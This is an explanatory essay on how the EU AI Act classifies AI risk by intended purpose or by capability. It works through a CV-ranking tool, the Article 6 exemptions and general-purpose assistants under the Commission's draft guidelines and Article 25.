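# Classifying the risk of general-purpose AI: by intended use, by capability, or across the lifecycle

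## What it means to classify an AI system by risk

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence usually sort AI systems into groups by how much harm they expect from each, and attach heavier duties to the riskier groups. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, works this way. The last of its rules for high-risk systems will apply from August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, states that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. That wording is a little odd, since a capability matters to a regulator only because somebody could do harm with it, but it points to a disagreement over how to classify AI. Some people want to judge a system by what its maker built it for, and others by what it can do. They also disagree about how often to repeat the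 judgment.

### Harm, risk and who is responsible

Harm means damage to something the law protects, such as a person's health, rights or property. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines 68 terms used in the Act, but harm is not one of them. The closest is "serious incident", which covers deaths, serious injuries to health, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious damage to property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination against a job applicant can therefore count as a serious incident, even without physical injury.

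Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A frequent nuisance and a very rare disaster can come out equal.

Assessment means estimating those two quantities, and classification means putting a system in a category that carries legal duties. Classification sometimes comes first. Under the AI Act, a hiring tool is generally high-risk because lawmakers put hiring on a list, and the provider studies the particular tool's risks as one of the resulting duties. *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993), an older law from the Council of the European Communities, used classes to determine who checked a device and how closely. It created four classes, based on the vulnerability of the human body and the dangers of a device's design and manufacture. Makers of class I devices could generally vouch for their own compliance. An outside inspection body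 had to look at production for class IIa, and at design as well for classes IIb and III. Class III devices also needed explicit authorisation before sale.

For AI, it also matters whether the label applies to a model or a system. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is the product built around it. A general-purpose AI model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, can competently perform many distinct tasks and fit into many products. A general-purpose AI system, such as the chat assistant ChatGPT, is built on such a model and can itself serve many purposes. One model can be part of thousands of systems, most of them made by companies that had no part in training it.

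The provider is the company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. If a software firm sells an assistant and a supermarket chain uses it to shortlist cashiers, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A person who asks the assistant for a soup recipe at home is neither.

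Three more terms describe what people do with a system, or could do:

- Intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.
- Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use outside that purpose which one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.
- Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to do it, whether or not its maker intends that use.

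Article 3 does not define capability in general, only the "high-impact" capabilities of the most advanced models. Performance, which it does define, is much narrower: a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A regulator could not learn from a letter-writing assistant's performance, in this sense, whether it can also produce working malware.

Finally, a system has a lifecycle. The definitions in Article 3 mark most of its stages, although the article doesn't list them. Developers design the system, train it on data, tune it against separate validation data and test it. The provider places it on the market, and deployers use it while the provider monitors it. Someone may then modify it substantially. At the end, the provider either withdraws it, which stops further supply, or recalls it from organisations already using it.

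### Where "intended purpose" comes from

The concept of intended purpose in European AI law comes from product safety law, where the same article faces different requirements depending on what the buyer will do with it, as Boine and Rolnick (2023) explain in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*. Their example is the geotextile, a permeable synthetic fabric that engineers lay in the ground to reinforce or drain it. Fabric for roads falls under the standard EN 13249 (nlfnorm.cz, *Geotextiles and geotextile-related products*, 2016). Fabric for reservoirs and dams falls under EN 13254, which lists the functions it has to fulfil there as filtration, separation, reinforcement and protection (EVS, *Geotextiles and geotextile-related products*, 2016). Boine and Rolnick cite different numbers. The one they give for roads, EN 15382, covers watertight barriers and does not apply to geotextiles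 (BSI, *Geosynthetic barriers*), but this error does not affect their point. The manufacturer has to declare the fabric's intended use before anyone can choose the right tests for it.

Consumer law has a similar idea, called fitness for purpose. Boine and Rolnick describe a case in which a French court cancelled the sale of a pony after six months because the animal was two centimetres too tall. The extra height would not have been a defect for most buyers, but this buyer wanted the pony for competitions with a height limit.

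The legal wording also has a long history. A directive on active medical implants, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, defined intended purpose as the use for which a device is intended "and for which it is suited", according to the manufacturer's instructions. In 1993, the Council of the European Communities dropped the suitability requirement and added labels and promotional materials to the documents that determine intended purpose. The AI Act's definition closely follows that wording but adds technical documentation and the conditions of use. The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments did not change the definition.

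The European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), counts as intended use both the use the manufacturer states and the ordinary use that follows from a product's design and construction. Manufacturers must consider how the average user would reasonably use the product, but only where that behaviour is lawful and readily predictable. For example, a company that makes machine tools for trained, supervised workers is not responsible when a rental firm hands them to untrained consumers. The AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse does not contain the word "lawful", so on its face it covers more behaviour.

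General-purpose AI is hard to fit into this scheme because the maker may have no particular use in mind. In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission proposed to judge an application by whether both its sector and its intended use involved significant risks. GPT-3, then one of the best language models, came out in June of that year with no intended purpose, ten months before the Commission published its draft AI Act. Boine and Rolnick argue that the drafters had in mind simple statistical software, such as programs that score defendants or loan applicants, and that lawmakers later added general-purpose models to a text written for something else.

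One way to defend classification by intended use is to distinguish the uses a provider intends from those it merely fails to prevent. Dessislava Savova, a lawyer quoted in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, thinks providers could make that argument, as long as their own documents don't mention high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, are stricter. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where its capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. A system's capabilities can therefore affect its classification even under a test based on intended purpose.

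### Two questions that people run together

Classifying an AI system by risk involves two decisions: whether the risk label applies to a use or a capability, and whether to assign it once before sale or repeatedly. "Intended use" covers only the first decision, while "capability across the lifecycle" covers both. The decisions are independent, so a label based on intended use could also be reassessed across the lifecycle.

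| | Decided once, before sale | Decided repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Label attaches to a use | A manufacturer tests a geotextile against the road standard and sells it for roads | A device maker keeps re-estimating the risks of the intended use and of foreseeable misuse for as long as the device is on the market |
| Label attaches to a capability | A developer tests a new model for hacking skill, records the result and releases it | A developer runs the hacking test during training, before release and after each update |

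The top right cell describes established practice. Medical device law starts from a device's intended use and now requires manufacturers to manage risk continuously throughout the device's life. General product law can also reopen a risk judgment when a product is modified. *The New Blue* (2022), by the law firm Cooley, sets out the Blue Guide's three conditions for treating a modified product as new: its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard is different or the risk is higher; and someone is supplying the altered product. The AI Act has a comparable rule for a "substantial modification" of a system already on the market.

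Classification by capability, in the bottom row, can involve either a single check or repeated ones. A law could set a capability threshold and require models to be measured against it only on release day. The unpredictability of a model's uses is therefore an argument for the bottom row, but it has little bearing on how often to check. Changes to systems after sale are an argument for repeated checks, in the right-hand column, whether classification is by use or by capability. The AI Act falls into several cells, with a list of high-risk uses for systems and a separate systemic-risk tier for the most capable models.

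### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. An assistant handles a million requests a month, of three sorts. People ask it to draft letters, they ask it health questions, and a few employers have it rank job applicants. To estimate the expected harm, take each use, multiply the number of requests by the probability that a request leads to harm and by the severity of that harm, and add up the results:

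expected harm = sum over uses of (requests × probability of harm × severity)

Severity is in arbitrary units, where 1 is an embarrassing mistake in a letter, 50 is a qualified applicant wrongly rejected and 100 is a patient who delays treatment.

| Use | Requests | Probability of harm | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 900,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 9 |
| Health questions | 99,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 990 |
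| Ranking applicants | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | | 1,499 |

Drafting makes up 90% of the traffic but less than 1% of the harm. If word spreads among employers, ranking might grow to 10,000 requests while drafting falls to 891,000. Ranking would then contribute 5,000 to the total harm, drafting about 8.9, and health questions still 990. The total would be about 5,999, four times what it was, even though less than 1% of the requests changed.

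The model is the same as before, so a test of its capabilities would give the same result in both months. So would a reading of the provider's instructions, if the provider had not changed them. The AI Act's rule on substantial modifications may not cover the shift either, because it defines a modification as a change to the system, and here only the customers changed. The provider would have to notice the shift in the usage data.

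The severity scores are open to doubt because someone has to decide that a lost job is half as bad as a delayed treatment, and no measurement can settle that. If a wrongful rejection had a severity of 5, the total would rise from 1,049 to about 1,499, an increase of 43% instead of the 300% given by the original figures. The total also doesn't show who is harmed, which matters a good deal if most of the rejected applicants belong to one group.

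### The main reason for each approach

The best reason to classify by use is that expected harm depends heavily on use. With the same model, the expected harm in the example would be 10 if all million requests were for drafting and 500,000 if they were all for ranking applicants. A rule based on use can put stricter requirements on the uses that cause more harm without burdening people who only draft letters. It also makes it clearer what the provider should test. Boine and Rolnick point out that the 2021 draft of the AI Act limited testing to what the intended purpose required, so checking for bias against protected groups might be enough for a tool that sorts CVs.

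The central argument for classifying by capability is that nobody can list all the rows of the table in advance. Another invented row could be a single request in the million, from someone planning an attack, with a 1 in 100 chance of causing harm of severity 1,000,000. That row would add 10,000 to the total, more than all the other rows combined. No provider would list this use as an intended purpose, but a developer can still find out whether the model is able to help with such an attack before the model goes into thousands of products.

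A single decision before sale gives companies fixed duties that they know before they invest. It also lets the authority refuse a dangerous product before anyone relies on it.

The reason to assess risk repeatedly is that the estimates change. Users find new tasks for a system, developers update it, and months of real use can correct probabilities that were partly guesses before release.

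## A hiring tool under the EU AI Act

Suppose a software firm sells employers a tool that only ranks job applicants. A recruiter uploads a job description and a few hundred CVs, and the tool returns a score for each applicant and a list of the top five, which the recruiter is free to ignore. Boine and Rolnick thought the Act's drafters had simple, single-purpose software like this in mind, so classification by intended purpose should work here if it works anywhere.

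A second product reads the same CVs, but it only copies each applicant's education and past jobs into a standard format and saves the result in a database that recruiters can search.

### Classifying the ranking tool

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for providers, starts with whether the product is an AI system and what purpose its provider has specified. To count as an AI system, software must infer from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A tool that learned from past hires how to score CVs does this, but a spreadsheet filter that drops everyone with less than five years' experience probably doesn't. The tool's purpose is easy to establish because the firm advertises it as a way to rank applicants.

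There are then two routes to high-risk status. Article 6(1) covers regulated products. As the European Commission reads it, the system must be a product under one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a check by an outside body before sale. Annex I includes the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices, so AI that helps to steer a surgical robot could be high-risk by this route. The ranking tool isn't, because Annex I includes no law on recruitment software.

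Article 6(2) also classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the current text, lists eight areas, from biometrics to the courts, with specific uses under each. Under point 4, on employment, letter (a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, such as by filtering applications or evaluating candidates. Letter (b) covers what happens after hiring, such as promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of staff. The ranking tool falls under letter (a), and the European Commission's draft guidelines use almost the same product as an example.

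On the Commission's reading, the tool is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision, because human review does not change what the tool is for. It is enough that the tool appreciably influences the decision, for instance by placing some applicants at the top of the list. The provider has to classify the tool before putting it on the market, so it cannot wait to see how employers use it.

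The guidelines also include a case where classification depends on purpose rather than capability. When a job seeker uses AI to compare her skills with a set of vacancies and rank the vacancies, and only she receives the results, the Commission places the system outside point 4(a). The employer's tool falls under that point, even though both tools could use identical software to match a CV to a job description.

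### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk category if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task.
- (b) It improves the result of something a human has already completed.
- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
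- (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

According to the European Commission, a provider checks the four conditions and does not separately assess how dangerous the product is, even though the article's opening words refer to systems that pose no significant risk of harm.

The ranking tool qualifies for none of the four exemptions. Scoring applicants is a value judgement, so it is not a narrow procedural task. The tool also doesn't improve the result of completed human work, because no human has finished judging the applicants. Exemption (c) is for software that reviews completed decisions, but this tool evaluates people who are still waiting for one. The Commission limits exemption (d), for preparatory tasks, to work such as indexing files or supplying general background information. A system that evaluates or makes a recommendation about a particular case goes beyond preparation,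 so a vendor can't rely on this exemption by saying that a shortlist merely prepares for the interviews, though it is the most tempting of the four to claim.

Even a system that meets one of the conditions stays high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act borrows from data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or reliability. Predicting which applicants will do well in a job is almost by definition profiling, so the firm could have checked this rule first and skipped the other four steps.

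The profiling rule also protects recruiters. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics. It might have qualified for the exemption under (c), but it doesn't because it profiles the interviewers. A similar audit that uses anonymised records keeps the exemption.

The CV organiser is classified differently. It handles personal data but doesn't evaluate anyone, and the draft guidelines exempt a system that organises information from CVs in a searchable database. They describe this as a narrow procedural task but cite letter (d), the exemption for preparatory tasks. This looks like a drafting error, but it makes little difference because the Commission accepts that one task can be both.

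A small feature can determine whether a product is exempt. The organiser can convert file formats, put degrees into standard categories, check a lawyer's bar membership against the official register and schedule interviews, and still be exempt. If it starts to label CVs "useful" and "less useful", it will probably lose the exemption. The same should be true if its search function lists applicants by how well they fit the vacancy, since that is a ranking, whatever the vendor calls it. The European Commission's overview of the Act gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use, which is consistent with the guidelines only if "sorting" means ranking people.

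A vendor cannot avoid the rules by selling the organiser and a scoring module as separate products that work together. The Commission would treat them as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals.

The provider decides whether an exemption applies, without needing anyone's approval. Before sale, it must write down its reasons and register the product in an EU database. Authorities can demand those written reasons, reclassify the product, and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules.

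### Duties after classification

Risk is assessed repeatedly only once a system's intended purpose has made it high-risk. The firm with the ranking tool has to manage risk for as long as the tool exists, whereas the firm with the CV organiser has to keep a file and enter the tool in a database.

Before sale, a high-risk system goes through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For employment tools, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

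Article 9 requires a risk management system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9 Risk Management System*, a law firm's copy of the provision, describes it as a "continuous iterative process" that runs through the entire lifecycle, with regular review and updating. For the ranking tool, one round might go as follows:

1. The provider identifies the foreseeable risks of the intended use. Perhaps the tool marks down gaps in employment, which would hurt people who took time off for illness or to raise children.
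2. It estimates those risks, both in the intended use and under foreseeable misuse. An employer might reject everyone below a certain score without opening their CVs, although the instructions say to read them.
3. It looks for further risks in the data it has collected since the tool went on sale.
4. It takes measures against what it has found, and in due course begins again.

The possibility of misuse doesn't make a narrow product with clear instructions high-risk, but once the product is classified as high-risk for another reason, the provider has to plan for misuse.

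Testing whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants requires knowing which applicants are disabled, but data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use it to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, isn't sufficient. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces that year's amending regulation, shows that this permission now extends to deployers. An employer can therefore use such data to test its own rankings for bias, although the permission doesn't oblige it to.

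Article 72 covers monitoring after sale. According to AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the original law, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that the system still complies. Employers could supply some of the data, such as how many applicants from each group reached the interview stage. Article 72 requires a provider to look for shifts in use like the one in the earlier worked example only if its system is already high-risk.

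The European Commission's *Article 43* requires, in paragraph 4, a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the modified system stays with the employer that already has it. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists two kinds of change that count, those that may affect compliance, such as new software architecture, and those that alter the system's intended purpose. Replacing the language model inside the ranking tool could well be a change that may affect compliance. If the firm began to sell the tool for choosing which employees to promote, its intended purpose would change even if the code stayed the same.

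The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose the ranking tool adjusts the weight it gives to each skill every month, based on recruiters' feedback. If the provider set the limits of those adjustments in advance, documented them and covered them in the first conformity assessment, the monthly changes don't require a new assessment. This saves a lot of paperwork but makes the first assessment harder, because the provider has to show that a range of future versions would comply. If the tool changes beyond that range, the exception no longer applies.

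### How the list can change

Annex III's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, so a harmful use that isn't on it doesn't count as high-risk under the annex until it is added. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The new use must fall within one of the annex's eight existing areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed.

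To judge that risk, the Commission looks at the systems' intended purpose, but also at how widely people use them, what harm they have already caused, whether the people affected can opt out, how much power the deployer has over those people, and whether a bad outcome is reversible. It also weighs the benefits. Some of what it considers doesn't affect how a single product is classified. When revising the list, for example, the Commission considers whether a human can override the system, but that ability doesn't change the classification of a ranking tool already on the list.

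The Commission can remove a use from the list if it no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. It can also add to or modify the four exemptions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete an exemption if such evidence shows that deletion is needed to maintain protection.

Article 112, in AGORA's copy of the original law, requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the list needs amending. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether Annex III needs new areas. Adding an area would require the Parliament and the Council to vote on an ordinary amendment to the Act, so the list can be updated fairly quickly to cover a new kind of hiring tool, but only slowly to cover a danger in a field that lawmakers left out.

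### What changed in 2026

The duties for hiring tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including the ranking tool, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

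The reasons given in the regulation's preamble are delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The Commission was also late with its classification guidelines for providers, which were due by 2 February 2026. It published the draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

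Most of the steps described above kept their wording:

| Step | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Annex I route, Article 6(1) | Narrower definition of a safety component; machinery moved to a separate regime |
| Annex III route, exemptions and profiling rule, Article 6(2) to (4) | None |
| Database entry for exempt systems, Annex VIII | Two items deleted |
| Risk management, Article 9 | None |
| Monitoring after sale, Article 72 | Commission guidance with a template, due by 2 September 2027, in place of a binding template |
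| New assessment after a substantial modification, Article 43(4) | None |
| Changes to the list, Articles 7 and 112 | None |

The new definition of a safety component gives intended purpose more weight. A component now has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and under the preamble, the provider determines that purpose. But a component also counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider intended. The Annex I route therefore includes a test of consequences, which point 4 of Annex III lacks.

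The change to the database matters more for hiring. The original Act required a provider claiming an exemption to enter a short summary of its grounds and the countries where the product was available. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, lawmakers deleted both requirements. The provider still has to name the exemption it relies on, and authorities can still ask for its full reasoning, but employers and rejected applicants will no longer find a summary in the database.

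The high-risk rules also leave a gap for older products. They apply to a ranking tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Tools for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private employer could keep using an old tool indefinitely, and the lifecycle duties might never apply to it. This gives vendors a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would fix flaws.

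### Why a list suits narrow products

The ranking tool has essentially one use, so a table of its expected harm, like the one in the earlier worked example, would have a single row. Anyone who knows what the tool is for knows most of what could go wrong, and lawmakers can decide in advance that this use deserves strict rules.

A list also makes the duties predictable. The firm can read point 4(a) before it writes any code and include the cost of compliance in its price. If it doesn't want the duties, it can build the CV organiser instead. This incentive is useful because it steers firms that can't afford a proper risk assessment away from judging people. Phrases like "appreciably influences" leave room for argument, but the central cases are clear.

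The burden also falls on the party that chooses the purpose. The firm that makes a tool to rank applicants does the risk assessment, and it is in the best position to know which applicants and jobs to test for. A company that only supplies a language model or a text-extraction component mostly has to give that firm the information and technical help needed to comply.

An employer that later turns the CV organiser into a scoring tool changes its purpose, so under Article 25 the employer becomes the provider and takes on the high-risk duties. The original firm must then share documentation and known limitations and provide technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

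A list of uses puts a well-tested ranking tool in the same category as a carelessly built one, and some critics object that nobody measured the risks on which the list is based. Such a list is also harder to justify when a product can do many things besides rank applicants, as a general-purpose assistant can.

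## A general-purpose assistant used to rank job applicants

An employer can shortlist job applicants with a general-purpose assistant instead of a specialised ranking tool. Suppose a supermarket chain pays for a chat assistant that its vendor sells for "any office work". A recruiter uploads 200 CVs and a job description and asks for the five best applicants. The assistant returns five names, with a score and a reason for each. The applicants face the same risks as they would with the specialised tool.

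In this case, however, no document describes the assistant as a way to rank applicants. The vendor built it for drafting, summarising and whatever else customers think of, and the recruiter thought of using it for hiring. The duties of a provider of a high-risk system must fall on the vendor, on the supermarket chain or on nobody.

### How a user becomes the provider

Article 25(1) of the AI Act covers companies that did not make a system but do something to it that changes who should answer for it. The European Commission restates the rule in paragraph 14 of its draft guidelines. A company takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

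- (a) It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, as a staffing agency might with a ranking tool. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- (b) It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- (c) It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. This expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

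Letter (c) seems to fit the supermarket chain well. If it applies, the chain has to do everything that the maker of the ranking tool had to do. That is a lot to ask of a company that didn't train the model, can't inspect the training data, and may not know whether next month's update will change the rankings.

It is also unclear what counts as changing the purpose. The provider's own documents determine the intended purpose, and a recruiter's request doesn't change them. Perhaps the purpose changes only when the employer makes ranking applicants with the assistant a regular practice, for example by saving a standard prompt for scoring CVs and telling every branch to use it. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses, argues in its reply to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), that any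 high-risk use by a customer changes the purpose. By that standard, the recruiter's first request would be enough.

A third view, from the law firm DLA Piper's commentary *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), is that the user of a tool like ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot decides on the specific use and therefore defines the intended purpose. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that refers to the use "intended by the provider". It better describes what happens after letter (c) has applied, when the employer has become the provider and its own purpose is the one that counts.

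Letter (c) also requires that the system was not already high-risk, and this condition probably matters more than the meaning of "change". If the vendor's intended purpose includes ranking applicants, the supermarket chain does not change that purpose by ranking them. The chain is then an ordinary deployer, with lighter duties, and the vendor has been selling a high-risk system all along. So the answer depends on what the intended purpose of a product is when its vendor sells it for everything.

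### What paragraph 12 adds

The Commission deals with this in paragraphs 10 to 13 of the draft. It repeats the Act's definitions in paragraph 10. In paragraph 11, it asks providers to describe a system's functions and envisaged uses unambiguously, and to list the contexts if there are several. In paragraph 13, it directs providers in doubt to a service desk and to national authorities.

Almost all of the argument is about paragraph 12, which sets two conditions:

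1. The vendor's materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions".
2. Those materials do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses.

If both hold, the Commission treats the system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. It says this applies "in particular" where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A vendor cannot avoid this classification just by stating an exclusion, for example in its terms of service, if its examples or product positioning effectively promote the excluded use. Vendors should describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all their materials.

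The Commission also counts contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which the Act's definition of intended purpose doesn't mention. This helps vendors a little, because a contract that bans a use becomes evidence that the product isn't intended for it, but an authority will consider the ban together with the vendor's advertisements.

### Four vendors

Take four invented vendors whose assistants all run on the same model. A test of what the model can do would give one answer for all of them. Paragraph 12 does not:

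| What the vendor does about hiring | Is the assistant high-risk? | Who has the provider's duties if the supermarket chain ranks applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentions it | Yes | The vendor |
| Forbids it in the terms of service and is silent elsewhere | Probably | Probably the vendor |
| Forbids it in the terms of service but advertises it | Yes | The vendor |
| Forbids it, and every other high-risk use, in all materials and blocks it technically | No | The supermarket chain, if it gets round the block |

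The silent vendor promises help with "any office work", and its instructions explain how to upload documents. Both conditions hold, so the assistant is high-risk, even though the vendor never encouraged anyone to rank applicants and may not have thought of it. Classification comes before sale, so no customer needs to have tried it either. Annex III also covers credit scores, exam marks and asylum applications, and the vendor is equally silent about those. On a literal reading, its product has all of these purposes at once, and the vendor would presumably have to assess the risks of each. The draft does not explain how to do that for a product with no fixed list of tasks.

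The vendor that bans the use only in its terms of service is the hardest to classify. Its website doesn't mention hiring but promises help with everything. Its materials arguably fail to exclude the use "consistently", since only one document contains the ban. The warning about mere assertions supports the opposite reading, because it covers vendors whose presentation effectively provides for or promotes the forbidden use, and a general promise about office work may not go that far. On balance, the Commission's request to describe limits in all materials favours a high-risk classification, although the Commission wrote "should" there. Cases like this make it fair for BSA to ask for clear examples of when contractual and documentary limits are consistent enough.

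A vendor that forbids hiring uses in its terms but advertises them on its website has no such excuse, because promotional material counts towards intended purpose under the Act's definition. A web page headed "Find your best candidates in seconds" is promotional material, so this assistant would be high-risk even if the Commission had never written paragraph 12. The combination is plausible, since DLA Piper observes that many providers of general-purpose products explicitly mention human resources, recruitment or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

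The vendor that forbids use in hiring everywhere avoids the high-risk label if it also excludes the other listed uses. A ban on hiring alone would leave credit scoring within the deemed purpose. The technical block goes further than paragraph 12 requires, because the Commission asks vendors to describe limits but says nothing about enforcing them. The block would still help the vendor in a dispute with an authority, because it makes the use less feasible and shows that the ban is not only contractual.

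Such a block is hard to build. The software would have to detect that a user has combined CVs with a job description and wants a comparison. But a job seeker who asks which of ten vacancies suits her best may upload similar documents, and the Commission places that use outside the employment category. The vendor would need to know who is asking, or accept refusing some harmless requests.

If the supermarket chain gets round the block, letter (c) applies and the chain becomes the provider. A vendor that clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't owe the chain documentation or technical access, and without those the chain can hardly assess the system's conformity. In practice, the duty to assess it works as a ban, and a recruiter who wants software to rank people has to buy a product made for that purpose. That seems reasonable, as long as the employer knows about the exclusion before it starts.

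### Purpose or capability?

BSA's September paper, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems...* (2026), contains the sharpest criticism of paragraph 12. BSA argues that a general-purpose system can serve many purposes, and no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use. If a provider has to prevent all of them to avoid the high-risk label, then the label depends on what the system can do rather than on its intended purpose. In July, BSA had gone further, arguing that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together effectively eliminate the category of general-purpose systems.

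Large model providers have made the same argument, and Abel Dantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, calls it a straw man. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission technical advice and has roughly 180 members, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. He reads paragraph 12 as covering a general system only if the provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit the high-risk uses. On his reading, a provider can meet the duties for the high-risk parts, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that blocks the high-risk uses, but it can't sell an unrestricted product for every use without meeting those duties.

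Dantas's reading is closer to the draft's wording than BSA's. BSA's paper attaches the high-risk label to any use that is "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", but in the draft those words come after the two conditions about the vendor's materials and describe only the clearest cases. BSA also writes of preventing every high-risk use, whereas the Commission asks the vendor to limit or exclude such uses in its materials. Other passages of the draft support Dantas's reading. The Commission states that a system whose intended purpose includes no listed use cannot be high-risk under Annex III. A footnote adds that software for evaluating tenders isn't high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of judging an offer from a self-employed person, so long as it doesn't in effect select or evaluate the person instead of the proposal.

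BSA wants the Commission to delete the words about feasible and foreseeable uses. This would probably achieve little, since the deeming rule is in the previous sentence and would remain. It might even hurt a vendor whose broadly advertised product is very bad at comparing CVs, because the vendor could no longer cite that weakness as a reason to leave hiring out of the product's purpose.

BSA's point about the default is stronger. General-purpose products are broadly applicable by definition, so nearly every chat assistant meets the first condition, and its classification then depends on which uses the vendor excludes. If the vendor says nothing, the assistant is high-risk by default. DLA Piper describes this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks the bar for rebutting it may be high. The presumption is also open to legal challenge, because the Act's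 definition refers to a use "specified" in the provider's information, and a silent vendor could argue that it has specified nothing about hiring. An authority could answer that "any office work" includes the work of the personnel office. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter.

Dantas is less convincing on how easily vendors can block particular uses. He points out that ChatGPT refuses to give instructions for bombs or bioweapons, although its training data contains enough information to produce them, and concludes that vendors can block high-risk uses in the same way. People do sometimes get round such refusals. More importantly, instructions for a bomb are dangerous whoever asks for them, whereas a comparison of five CVs is high-risk when an employer asks for it and harmless in a training exercise. The example shows that vendors can restrict their products,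 but not that they can do so by purpose. Dantas doesn't really need the example, since paragraph 12 requires only that limits be described, not that they be technically enforced.

### What is left of Article 25

BSA also complains that the draft overrides Article 25. In its September paper, it argues that whoever changes a system's purpose should be solely responsible for the result, and that the Commission would leave part of the liability with an upstream company that has no control over the change. Customers and regulators would then not know whom to hold accountable.

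Paragraph 12 removes some cases from letter (c), but not all. A customer who uses the system in a way the vendor has consistently excluded still becomes the provider. If the vendor has excluded nothing, the vendor is the only provider. The two rules are compatible because letter (c) covers only systems that were not already high-risk.

Under BSA's alternative, any high-risk use by a customer would change the intended purpose. A supermarket chain that followed the advice in a vendor's advertisement would therefore become the provider, and the vendor would be free of the provider's duties. BSA also suggests that a system should not be classified as high-risk if its vendor clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Such a statement is much weaker than excluding those uses, because every vendor of a general assistant could truthfully make it and still sell to recruiters.

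The practical disagreement is about who can carry out the conformity assessment. BSA notes that vendors may have little control over, or knowledge of, what their customers do, and this is plainly right for software that runs on a customer's own machines. But if a thousand employers use the same assistant to rank applicants, BSA's rule would require a thousand assessments by companies that can't look inside the product. Under paragraph 12, the vendor would do a single assessment, with a good understanding of the product but a poor one of the jobs. That looks better for catching faults in the model, such as a bias against foreign names, but is worse for catching faults in how a particular employer uses the scores.

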